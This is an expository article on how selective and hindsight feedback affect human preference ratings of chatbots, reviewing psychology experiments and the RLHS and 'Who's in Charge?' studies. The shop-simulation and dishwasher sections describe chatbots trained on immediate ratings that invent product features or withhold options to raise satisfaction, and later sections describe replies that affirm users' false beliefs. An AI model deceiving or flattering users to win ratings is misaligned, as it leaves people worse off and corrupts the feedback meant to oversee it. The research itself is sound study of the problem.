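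Salem-Garcia, Palminteri and Lebreton (2023) argue in *Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes* that people give the learned value of the chosen option too much weight when they judge how sure to be of their choice. Suppose the chosen response in one pair has an 85% chance of working and the rejected one has an 80% chance, while in another pair the chances are 45% and 15%. The second choice is much clearer, but someone who judges mainly by the chosen response's value will feel surer about the first.

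With a good chatbot, most pairs look like the first one. A rater who judges confidence this way would become surer of their own judgement whenever the developer released a better model, even if they never looked at their success rate. This is an inference, since the experiments varied whether people won or lost money, not how often responses worked. But it fits the worrying result, in which people who got selective feedback on a run of mostly good outcomes were overconfident by 14 points. Users of a good model get the same kind of feedback.

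Salem-Garcia and colleagues also point out that these biases persist even though people see outcomes after every trial and could use them to correct their confidence. They attribute the biases partly to confirmatory updating, a tendency to learn more from outcomes that support the choice already made. Showing people both outcomes doesn't necessarily remove this tendency. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, found evidence of it in how people process the outcomes of options they turned down.

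Misplaced confidence may also make people slower to notice that something has changed. In a third experiment, Lebreton and colleagues warned 48 people that the odds might shift, then reversed them halfway through for half of the pairs. In the second half, people did better on gain pairs than on loss pairs when the odds stayed the same (P = 0.02), but this advantage disappeared when the odds had reversed. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who feel sure have less reason to look for a new strategy. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between gain and loss pairs after a reversal was not significant by itself. A rater who formed a view of one model and now rates its successor would face the same problem.

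### How people fill in the missing outcomes

Other experiments found no harm from selective feedback. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) tested the common worry that people learn badly from selective and biased feedback, and found that their participants performed no worse for it. They also found that people had partly reconstructed their experience of the task from what they knew about it in general, rather than only recording the outcomes they had seen.

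When people don't see an outcome, they store the one they think most likely, a process called constructivist coding. For example, an employer who turns down an applicant remembers the applicant as someone who would have done badly.

Three later experiments support this account. Henriksson and colleagues (2010), in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, used a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember, and compared assumptions about what people store when they get no feedback. In some conditions, whether participants got feedback depended on their decision, as it does for the employer. In others, it depended on the outcome, as it does for a software company that hears only from customers whose program crashed. The data favoured the assumption that people store the outcome they expect.

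Assuming that rejected applicants would have failed could help an employer judge new applicants accurately. Suppose the employer remembers only the people it hired, 80% of whom did well. Weak applicants would then look promising, because most of the people it remembers succeeded. If it also remembers the rejected applicants as failures, weak applicants look weak again. This memory is closer to the truth than one with only the people it hired, as long as most of those it rejected would in fact have failed.

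Not everyone seems to fill gaps in this way. In later experiments with feedback only on accepted cases, many participants behaved as if they were comparing new cases with remembered ones, and most of these invented outcomes for the cases they had rejected. Almost as many behaved as if they were reasoning about why the outcomes were missing. People who do this allow for the fact that the cases they see are a favourable selection, so they don't need to invent outcomes. People relied more on remembered cases when they were less certain how the task worked. Most preference raters are probably uncertain in this way, since nobody can give them a rule for which advice will work.

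### Accurate choices and inflated confidence

Raters who fill in unseen outcomes with the ones they expected could become overconfident without changing their choices. Suppose a rater has seen ten replies that begin with a clarifying question, and three of them worked. The rater decides that such replies usually fail, rejects the next twenty, and remembers each of those as a failure. The rater now remembers three successes in thirty, so their estimate of the success rate drops from 30% to 10% and seems to rest on three times as much evidence, although they have seen no new outcomes. They still reject these replies, just as they did when their estimate was 30%. If such replies actually work 70% of the time, the rater has become much more confident in a mistaken belief.

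A more careful way of filling the gap causes less damage. The learning model that Lebreton and colleagues fitted to their data needs both payoffs to update the context value, V. When the learner sees only the chosen payoff, R, the model substitutes the learner's current estimate, Q, of what the other symbol pays:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\left(\frac{R + Q}{2} - V\right)$$

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the estimate moves. If the rater filled gaps the same way, they would count each of the twenty rejected replies as 30% of a success, for a total of nine successes in thirty. The estimate would stay at 30%, but if the rater forgot that two thirds of the evidence was imagined, the apparent margin of error would shrink from about 28 percentage points to 16.

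In pairwise rating, the effect depends on what raters think of the responses they reject. The rater in the earlier example guesses, with a base rate of 80%, and sees 80 successes in 100 pairs. If they remember every rejected response as a failure, they will recall 80 pairs in which only the chosen response was good and none in which only the rejected one was, just as a perfect judge would. If they instead think most rejected responses would have worked, and so remember all of them as successes, they will recall 20 pairs in which only the rejected response was good and none in which only the chosen one was, and should conclude that their judgement is terrible. Constructivist coding therefore inflates confidence only in raters who think poorly of the responses they reject, and a rater choosing between two excellent answers might not think poorly of either.

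Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, come closest to connecting this process with overconfidence. Their participants learned to make yes-or-no decisions from several cues, as in hiring. Some got feedback after every decision, and others only after saying yes. The researchers also varied the share of cases that deserved a yes (20%, 50% or 80%).

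People with full feedback performed best, but after 300 trials the difference was small. This broadly agrees with Elwin and colleagues. Stewart and colleagues describe their results as partial support for constructivist coding. The lasting difference was in how often people said yes. When the base rate was 50% or 80%, people who got feedback only after a yes said yes less often than people with full feedback. When it was 20%, they reached about the same rate as people with full feedback but took longer.

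This is roughly what one would expect from the hot stove effect. The researchers' simulations suggested that the results may reflect overconfidence when people get no feedback. Someone who assumes that every refusal was correct would behave this way. But the researchers inferred overconfidence from people's choices, and a simulation that matches those choices does not rule out other explanations, such as caution. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to ask people both how sure they are and what they think happened in the cases they rejected.

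Preference raters can't become too cautious overall, because they have to pick one response from every pair. But they could keep avoiding one kind of response, and the results of Stewart and colleagues suggest that a few hundred outcomes might not correct that habit.

### Outcomes that reward the wrong choice

People sometimes learn nothing from the outcomes of the options they choose, even over hundreds of trials. In *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, Haffke and Hübner (2015) had people choose between two lotteries. The screen showed the odds and prizes of both, so the difficulty was in weighing the odds against the prizes.

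A typical problem would be a choice between a 60% chance of €1 and a 40% chance of €3. The first lottery pays 60 cents on average and the second pays €1.20, but many people choose the first for its better odds. The lottery with the better odds paid more on average in half of the problems, and the one with the bigger prize did in the rest.

Haffke and Hübner ran three experiments, each with 17 to 19 new participants who made 960 choices. In the first, participants got no feedback. In the second, they saw whether the lottery they had chosen paid out. In the third, they got a message whenever they had picked the lottery with the lower average payoff. The table shows how often they picked the one with the higher average payoff.

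| Feedback | Better odds worth more | Bigger prize worth more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| Outcome of the chosen lottery | 80.5% | 34.6% |
| Message after each wrong choice | 78.6% | 76.8% |

Outcome feedback didn't help people choose better. If anything, they relied slightly more on the odds as the session went on, even in the gambles where that was a mistake. A message after wrong choices raised the share of good choices in those gambles to 76.8%, and people seem to have learned from it quickly.

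Haffke and Hübner think outcome feedback failed because it was noisy and ambiguous. In the example above, the worse lottery pays out 60% of the time and the better one only 40%, so somebody who looks only at whether their choice paid off will conclude that the worse lottery is better.

Selective feedback may not have been the main problem in Haffke and Hübner's experiments. They had no condition in which people saw the outcomes of both lotteries, so they can't separate the effect of missing outcomes from the effect of chance. They also tested the three types of feedback in separate experiments and did not ask about confidence. Still, people did not learn to multiply a prize by its probability even after 960 outcomes. A rater who sees 100 outcomes that depend heavily on luck is unlikely to learn much more.

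The message after wrong choices resembles the quality checks that some paid raters get. The difference is that the right choice between lotteries can be calculated from their average payoffs, which nobody can do for a question such as whether to feed a cat and a dog side by side.

### Forecasters who always find out

Feedback can also make people less confident. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) showed participants ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, then asked them to forecast the next year's figure and state how likely their forecast was to fall within 20% of the true one. Participants did this for 20 countries in two sessions of ten. One group of 46 people saw the true figure after every forecast in the first session and got no feedback in the second. Another group of 41 got no feedback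 in either session.

The group that never received feedback was overconfident by 29 percentage points in the first session and 38 in the second. The group that received feedback was overconfident by 24 points in both sessions. The benefit lasted after the feedback stopped, so Niu and Harvey conclude that people had learned something and weren't just trying harder while someone checked their answers. More frequent feedback worked no better in a second experiment.

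The rise in confidence among forecasters who got no feedback is probably the most relevant result for paid raters. They became surer after making just ten judgements. Niu and Harvey think people expect practice to improve their performance whether or not it does. A new bonus for accurate forecasts in the second session might also have had some effect, but both groups were eligible for it. If practice alone raises confidence, a rater who has compared thousands of responses without any feedback could be more overconfident than one who gets selective feedback. Studies that compare only selective and full feedback would not detect this.

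Feedback made forecasters more realistic about how well they forecast, but it did not make their forecasts more accurate. It reduced their tendency to forecast too much inflation but also made their forecasts more erratic, and the average error was 0.88 percentage points in both groups.

This feedback was unconditional: participants saw the true figure whatever they had forecast, so they could tell how every other forecast would have done. Somebody who forecast 1.11% and learned that the answer was 0.48% could see that 0.50% would have been much closer. The outcome of one response doesn't show a preference rater how the other responses would have done. Niu and Harvey's result therefore supports giving raters full feedback more than it supports selective feedback.

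### From laboratory learners to preference raters

Symbols and lotteries are much simpler than chatbot responses, and some of the differences make learning harder for raters. Participants in Lebreton and colleagues' task had to learn which of two symbols paid more, whereas raters compare long texts that differ in length, tone, accuracy, structure and much else. Niu and Harvey review many experiments in which people predicted a number from several cues, such as a student's future grades from past marks and absences. When there were more than two or three cues, or the relationship was not linear, people generally learned nothing from outcome feedback. In more complex tasks, it sometimes made their predictions worse.

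Niu and Harvey favour the explanation that people can tell from an outcome that they were wrong, but not what to change. People learned faster when the cues were suggestions from different advisers, because they could then see whose suggestion had been closest. A rater with full feedback on two named models could make the same comparison. With selective feedback, the rater would see the outcome of only one model's response each time, and in many rating tasks raters don't know which model wrote which response.

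According to the same review, outcome feedback has reduced overconfidence when people answered a series of related questions, but mostly not when the questions were unrelated. For example, Winman and Juslin (1993) asked Swedes which of two causes of death was more common. Overconfidence disappeared by the fourth block of trials with feedback but remained without it. Keren (1988) used unrelated general knowledge questions, and feedback had no effect. A rater who judges only database queries might therefore learn how far to trust their judgement, while a rater who moves from pet care to tax law to wedding speeches might not. People in both experiments learned the correct answer, so selective feedback would presumably reduce overconfidence less.

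Participants in the laboratory also saw their payoff moments after choosing. By contrast, two weeks after choosing the separate rooms, the pet owner may not remember why that answer seemed better and may have changed the plan several times. The review includes one study with longer delays, in which people predicted football results each week and saw the previous week's results before they started again (Benson and Önkal, 1992). Over four weeks, the bias in their confidence fell, but other measures of the quality of their probabilities got worse. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice might explain either change.

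In another respect, raters have an advantage over the participants in these experiments. A programmer can learn from an error message why code failed, but a payoff of 10 cents doesn't show why a symbol paid badly. The experiments leave out that kind of learning almost entirely, so they may underestimate what people can learn from one-sided feedback on detailed work.

The size of the overconfidence is the result least likely to apply to preference raters. Lebreton and colleagues paid participants for accurate probabilities and told them that one symbol in every pair was better. Preference raters usually aren't paid for accuracy, and they may be comparing two equally good responses or expressing a taste that has no right answer. Their overconfidence could therefore be much larger or smaller than 14 points. The direction seems more likely to carry over, because people with selective feedback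 chose less well than people with full feedback but felt about as sure.

This question would be easiest to test with code. Researchers could show programmers pairs of functions, ask them to choose the better one and estimate the probability that they are right, and then run hidden tests on both. One group would see no results, one would see the results for the chosen function, and one would see the results for both. If raters varied as much as the participants in the 2019 experiment, and each made about 72 comparisons, around 45 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in overconfidence between two groups. The results would apply to responses whose consequences arrive within seconds and are easy to score, but would be a weaker guide to responses such as advice about a cat and a dog.

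## Do ratings improve when raters see the consequences first?

In the experiments on symbols, lotteries and forecasts, people made a judgement and then saw its consequences. Preference raters could also see the consequences before saying which response was better. The pet owner, for example, would keep the animals apart, see how the fortnight went, and only then rate the advice. A rating given after seeing real or simulated consequences is called hindsight feedback. Because the rater doesn't have to predict anything, it could produce better training data even if the rater's judgement never improves.

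### Ratings as forecasts

Raters who have seen no consequences have to imagine them, and people do this routinely, according to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers raters who compare unfinished reasoning, such as the first halves of two solutions to a maths problem. Neither half contains an answer, so the rater imagines how each will continue and prefers the one that seems more likely to reach a correct answer. If the rater expects a later mistake, the preference may reverse even though the text is the same. Raters also compare what they read with what the model could have written instead.

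Most training methods treat a preference as a sign of higher reward. Kim and colleagues treat it as a sign of lower regret, which they define for each step of the reasoning:

$$\text{Regret} = V^{*}(\text{context}) - Q^{\mu}(\text{context}, \text{step})$$

V* is the value of the best possible continuation from this point. Q is the value of taking the step and then continuing as μ, the model that produced it, normally would. If the best continuation is worth 0.9 and this step leads to 0.6 on average, the regret is 0.3.

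The researchers report that their method improved results on maths benchmarks and on datasets of human preferences. This is weak evidence about how raters think, since a training method can work better for other reasons. Their psychological claims rely on older research into how people imagine futures and alternatives. It seems plausible that raters also imagine the consequences of finished advice, because those consequences still lie ahead when they read it. If so, a rater comparing two pieces of advice always makes a forecast for each, and feedback on the chosen response can correct only one of them.

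### How a reply can inflate the forecast

Kim and colleagues want training methods to interpret these forecasts correctly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) see them as a weak point, because the chatbot's reply can change what the rater expects. They propose a remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

Their theory distinguishes two ways of valuing a conversation. The foresight value is how well the rater expects things to go, given what they believe after the conversation. The expected hindsight value is how well things would go on average according to a world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next. In simplified form:

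$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s w(s)\,U(s)$$

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well the person would do in it. The rater assigns that state probability b(s), and the world model assigns it probability w(s).

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop's records don't list the resolution of the cheapest set. Among similar sets, 30% have 8K. Buying a set with 8K is worth +1 to the customer, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot's reply describes the set as 8K, the customer may become 95% sure of it and buy. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the reply explains that nobody knows the resolution, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The false reply therefore gets a higher rating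 than the honest one immediately, but a lower rating in hindsight.

If the easiest way to get a high rating is to raise the customer's expectations, training will produce more replies that raise them, even if nobody intended to build a dishonest chatbot. Liang and colleagues call the result a positive illusion, in which replies invent or exaggerate good points and leave out bad ones. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once it is a target.

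Hindsight simulation replaces the rater's forecast with a simulated outcome. The chatbot gives advice, and a person, or a language model playing one, decides what to do. The world model simulates what follows from that decision, and the person rates the chatbot after seeing the result. Simulation avoids waiting for real consequences and the ethical problem of letting people suffer them.

The conversation may affect what the person decides, since good advice is supposed to do that. But it must not affect the prediction of what follows from a given decision. Developers can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The simulated outcomes may still be wrong, but the chatbot then can't get a better rating by distorting them.

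### One outcome or two

Ratings made in hindsight would differ depending on whether raters see the outcome of one response or both. Suppose raters compare an honest reply, whose advice works 70% of the time, with a flattering reply, whose advice works 50% of the time, and that the two outcomes are independent. On first reading, every rater prefers the flattering reply. In 100 such pairs, both pieces of advice would work in 35, only the honest one in 35, only the flattering one in 15, and neither in 15.

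| What raters see before rating | How they decide | Honest reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | First impression | 0% |
| Outcome of the flattering reply | Switch if it failed | 50% |
| Both outcomes | First impression settles ties | 35% |
| Both outcomes | A coin settles ties | 60% |
| Both outcomes | Leave ties out | 70% |

If exactly one of two responses would work, a rater who sees only the outcome of their choice can always end up with the right one by staying after a success and switching after a failure. Their final ratings then have 100% discrimination, even though they haven't become any better at judging a response by reading it.

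However, the rater can't tell which pairs these are. The rater still favors the flattering reply when both pieces of advice would have worked, and favors the honest reply for no good reason when neither would have. Real outcomes also come in degrees. After a mildly disappointing two weeks with separate rooms, the pet owner would not know whether to switch.

Seeing both outcomes helps only if raters handle ties well. If they fall back on their first impression whenever the outcomes match, they will prefer the flattering reply in 65% of pairs, and a reward model fitted to their choices will still score that reply higher. Letting raters record a tie would avoid this.

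### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested their method mainly in a simulated shop. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and saw three options but not their features. In some scenarios the customer also wanted the lowest price, and in some the prices were hidden. The chatbot had a list of each option's features, with a few marked as not specified.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the training labels in place of human raters. It talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy anything, and compared the service of two shops. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each chatbot they trained and kept 1,000 of them for validation.

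The researchers trained a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B in two main ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the chatbot keeps producing new replies during training and a reward model scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the chatbot on a fixed set of comparisons. With each method, the researchers trained one version on immediate ratings and another on ratings made with partial hindsight, which reveals only some of the relevant facts, such as whether the item the customer bought meets the requirement.

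The table gives the average satisfaction of the simulated customers, on a normalised scale, and their true utility, which measures how well they actually did.

| Training method | Ratings used | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

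A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have picked the worst of these four chatbots. Most customers gave the chatbot trained with PPO on immediate ratings five out of five, although their purchases served them badly. Partial hindsight narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility from 1.68 to 0.23.

Immediate ratings did more damage with PPO than with DPO (P = 0.0001 for true utility). One would expect this if the chatbot were learning to exploit the forecasts, because PPO lets it try new replies and reinforces those that score well. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that this happened.

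In one of the printed conversations, which closely resembles the earlier example, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set as 8K, although its own list gave no resolution for that set, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K.

The method did not depend on a much stronger world model. When the researchers used the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes, the simulations were less accurate, but true utility after PPO was still positive, at 0.12. However, outcomes in this shop are easy to simulate because facts such as whether a television has 8K can be looked up in a list. A particular dog's behavior would be harder to simulate because it can't be looked up.

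The effects partly carried over to other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented information, training on immediate ratings lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 57% to 50%, while training on hindsight ratings left it almost unchanged at 58%. On the hallucination tests in another benchmark, TrustLLM, training on immediate ratings made little difference to the average score (44% before and 43% after), while training on hindsight ratings raised it to 50%.

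Liang and colleagues published the work, which also covers restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, in the *Findings of ACL 2026* in July 2026. The chatbots they trained are small and old by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters and base models from 2023 and 2024 families. A stronger model might be better at raising false expectations or more reluctant to do so, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

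The researchers also checked whether their simulated customer resembled real ones. They had 30 people compare the two shops in each of 10 scenarios from the training set. The language model's preference matched the majority's in all 10, and its purchases and other actions matched people's with 95% accuracy. With only 10 scenarios, however, the true rate of agreement with the majority could be as low as about 69%, and a majority vote hides disagreement among the 30 people. The researchers' description of this check also doesn't mention participants seeing any outcomes before they chose, so the check supports using the language model as a stand-in for immediate ratings more than for hindsight ratings.

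### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online for a test and assigned each to one of 10 shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, whereas the model that did worst in the simulation was Llama-2-7B trained with PPO.

Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked about features and prices by choosing from a few set questions. The researchers had generated the replies in advance. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate in the table comes from that last choice.

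| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants' immediate ratings of the two chatbots differed by an average of 0.05 points, well within the margin of error of roughly 0.3. After they learned the outcomes, participants rated the hindsight-trained chatbot about one point higher, in line with how well they had actually done. This is the most direct evidence on whether ratings improve when raters see the consequences first, and in this experiment they clearly did.

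Some of that improvement comes from the study's design. The researchers gave participants a requirement and later told buyers whether their purchase met it. True utility depends on much the same facts, so hindsight ratings were almost bound to follow it more closely. Real customers, by contrast, often find out that they wanted the wrong thing, or that they can't see the difference 8K makes from where they sit. Participants also spent no money of their own, and most finished within about five minutes.

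The experiment did not test whether seeing outcomes made participants better judges. Each participant took part in only one scenario, so nobody could apply what they had learned to another chatbot reply. To test this, researchers would have to give each participant a long series of scenarios, show outcomes in the early ones, and see whether immediate ratings improved in the later ones.

Immediate ratings became more informative when the chatbot was more truthful. Among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, those who were more satisfied immediately also tended to do better (P = 0.0005). The researchers found no such relationship for the other chatbot (P = 0.47). Since they assigned participants at random, the most likely explanation is that truthful replies give people a sound basis for judgment. If a rater's immediate ratings become more accurate after such training, the reason may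 therefore be a better chatbot rather than greater skill at rating.

### What the shoppers never learned

Although this feedback arrived before the final rating, it was still selective. Buyers learned only about the item they had bought, not the other two. Non-buyers learned nothing new before their second rating, so the average change from first to second rating probably understates how much buyers changed their minds.

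If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that nothing in the shop has 8K, the customer leaves without buying and never discovers the mistake. Much as people in the experiments by Stewart and colleagues often said yes too rarely, a chatbot trained on ratings like these might learn to discourage buying, because a non-buyer can't be disappointed by a purchase. Ratings from satisfied buyers counter this, and the positive utility in both experiments suggests that any such effect was too small to cancel the benefits.

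Liang and colleagues print a conversation in which partial hindsight failed. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see any prices. These were the options:

| | Price | Adjustable racks |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $950 | Yes |
| Option B | $770 | Yes |
| Option C | $584 | Not specified |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that A and C had adjustable racks and suggested C as the cheaper one. The customer bought C, which may not have had adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight told the customer that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A and said they had no information about B or C.

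The researchers describe this second reply as withholding information, but it was also false, because B had adjustable racks and cost $180 less. Partial hindsight would not have exposed this. The customer would have learned that A's racks were adjustable, as promised, and could reasonably have given the chatbot a high rating. The researchers acknowledge that partial hindsight might still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or deceive customers about them, because the customer learns nothing about the other items.

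Oracle hindsight gives the customer all the facts, including those about the items they did not buy. The researchers tested it on Llama-2-7B with DPO and report that it aligned satisfaction with true utility. With oracle hindsight, the customer would have learned about the $770 dishwasher and could have rated the chatbot lower.

In a simulated shop, revealing everything takes almost no effort because the researchers wrote the feature lists themselves. For the pet owner, the equivalent of oracle hindsight would include how the shared meals would have gone. Liang and colleagues included partial hindsight because it is closer to what people usually experience, but it lets a chatbot mislead people about whatever they did not choose.

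### Hindsight for both responses

The simulated customer compared two conversations, one from each shop, but Liang and colleagues do not make clear whether it saw the outcomes of both. They describe customers who make a purchase, observe the outcome, and give feedback based on their overall satisfaction, which suggests that each conversation had its own simulated outcome. But the comparison prompt printed in the paper includes no outcomes, only the two conversations and a question about which shop's service was more satisfactory. This may be the prompt for immediate ratings, with a separate version for hindsight.

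If the language model saw both outcomes, it had full feedback on the two conversations, although each outcome might still cover only the item the customer bought. If it saw only one, the results would show what hindsight about a single conversation can achieve. Utility improved either way, but we can't tell from that how much of the improvement depended on seeing both outcomes.

The theory does assume both. Theorem 1 in the paper considers a rater who compares two sequences of events, A and B, and sees N steps of consequences for each. The probability that the rater prefers A lies in this range:

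$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta\left(R(A) - R(B) \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

R(A) and R(B) are the total values of the two sequences, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The number β sets how consistently the rater prefers the better sequence. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later consequences count for less. The best and worst possible results of a single step are r_max and r_min.

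The term after the ± sign is the largest possible error from stopping early. If γ is 0.9 and each step's result ranges from 0 to 1, this error is 9 when the rater sees no further steps, about 3.1 after 10, and about 0.4 after 30. With enough steps, the rater chooses as well as if they had seen all the consequences.

This result does not hold under selective hindsight. Suppose the rater follows the chosen response for 30 steps but has only a forecast for the rejected one. The uncertainty about the chosen response shrinks to 0.4, but the forecast for the rejected response can still be wrong by as much as 9, even if the rater follows the chosen response for another thousand steps.

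The theorem also leaves out errors in the world model's simulations, and it assumes that raters judge the consequences they see by their true value, apart from random inconsistency. It therefore supports showing raters a long stretch of accurate consequences for both responses, but it doesn't guarantee that simulated consequences will be accurate or that showing consequences for only one response will be enough.

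Liang and colleagues mention two further limits. Complex situations with many stages may need simulations that adapt to what the person does. People also differ in their preferences, tolerance of risk and expertise, so the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another. For example, a simulation could correctly predict that separate rooms would lead to a peaceful fortnight, without accounting for an owner in a studio flat who found the arrangement unbearable.

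### People who acted on a chatbot's advice

Outside a simulation, people can give hindsight ratings after acting on real advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a randomly assigned control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

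Of those who had discussed personal problems, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed them. People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following even the advice that a language model classed as high-stakes.

At the follow-up, participants rated the advice in hindsight, based on real consequences, by answering "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. If the researchers had studied only people with personal problems, they might easily have concluded that the advice was helping.

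That conclusion is doubtful because the gap between people who followed the advice and people who did not was almost the same in the control group (0.98 points, compared with 1.00). Average ratings of the advice also did not differ detectably between the control group and the people who had discussed personal problems. Straight after the conversation, the people who had discussed personal problems did slightly worse than the control group on a combined score from several well-being questionnaires, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

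People who followed advice also reported larger gains in well-being than people who did not, but this too was true in both groups. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better afterwards. Participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers expected. Like Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter, a person who follows a chatbot's career advice, works hard at it and feels better three weeks later can't tell how much of the improvement comes from their own effort.

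The trial shows that people's reports about advice they followed, even weeks later, can look encouraging when a comparison group reveals no particular benefit. It does not show that the advice was useless, because the control group also talked to a chatbot and the trial can't show how either group would have done without a conversation. Participants also did not compare two responses to the same problem. Finally, the trial can't show whether people recognise bad advice by its results, because the researchers filtered out replies that an automatic check flagged as potentially harmful.

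*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used language models to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

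Some conversations also contained signs that harm had already happened. Users described sending a partner or relative messages that the chatbot had drafted, then regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me". When users had acted against their own values in this way, approval was well below average. This fits the idea that people rate advice more accurately once they have seen what it led to.

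But approval stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. In the examples Sharma and colleagues summarise, some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what the chatbot had confirmed. They had experienced the consequences but interpreted them in light of the same false belief. A person who thinks the neighbours are spying on them may take the neighbours' irritation at being accused as proof.

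The low ratings after regret are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that they regret taking the advice is likely to press thumbs-down anyway. Each rating also applied to the whole conversation, and nobody asked users how they would have rated a different reply, so the feedback was again one-sided. The study also missed anyone who regretted the advice later but never returned to say so. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the researchers found signs of regretted or misaligned actions in only 0.018%, which they consider a probable lower bound.

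Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, their term for a reward model, would steer a chatbot away from such replies. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite the problematic replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to select among them. Selecting replies this way did not make the problematic ones much more or less common, so the model did not reliably filter them out, though it also did not favour them as users appeared to.

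## Can simulation show what the rejected response would have done?

The pet owner can introduce the cat and dog for the first time only once, but a language model can write an account of the fortnight under each response's advice. If both accounts were realistic, the owner would have full feedback without anyone following the rejected advice. Research groups now score chatbot replies by simulating what follows them, and since 2025 several have compared the simulated people with real ones.

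### Running both branches

A two-branch simulation needs a user simulator, which plays the person who asked the question, and a world model for whatever happens outside the conversation. One language model can do both jobs. For the pet owner, the procedure would be:

1. Write down everything that was fixed before the chatbot replied, such as the question, the owner's habits and the animals' temperaments. Where something is unknown, write several plausible versions.
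2. Copy this situation, and add the chosen response to one copy and the rejected response to the other.
3. In each copy, have the same user simulator decide what the owner does and the same world model decide how the animals react, until the fortnight is over.
4. Repeat with several random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random choices. If a run has a nervous cat in one branch, give it the same nervous cat in the other.
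5. Show the rater all the outcomes from both branches, since a single story from each could be vivid but untypical.

Suppose the chosen response succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the rejected one in 9 of 10. This is weak evidence that the owner chose wrongly. With three failures in total, one response must have fewer than the other, and if the two were equally good, it would be the rejected one half the time. The 95% confidence intervals are about 49% to 94% for the chosen response and 60% to 98% for the rejected one. Someone who began with no idea of either success rate should now put the chance that the rejected response is better at about 71%. Reliably distinguishing true success rates of 80% and 90% would take about 200 runs per branch.

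The owner can still learn something from 20 runs. Both pieces of advice usually worked in the simulation, so the real peaceful fortnight is weak evidence of good judgement. More runs, even 10,000, would only narrow the intervals around the simulator's predictions, which may not match how real cats and dogs behave.

### Scoring replies by what follows them

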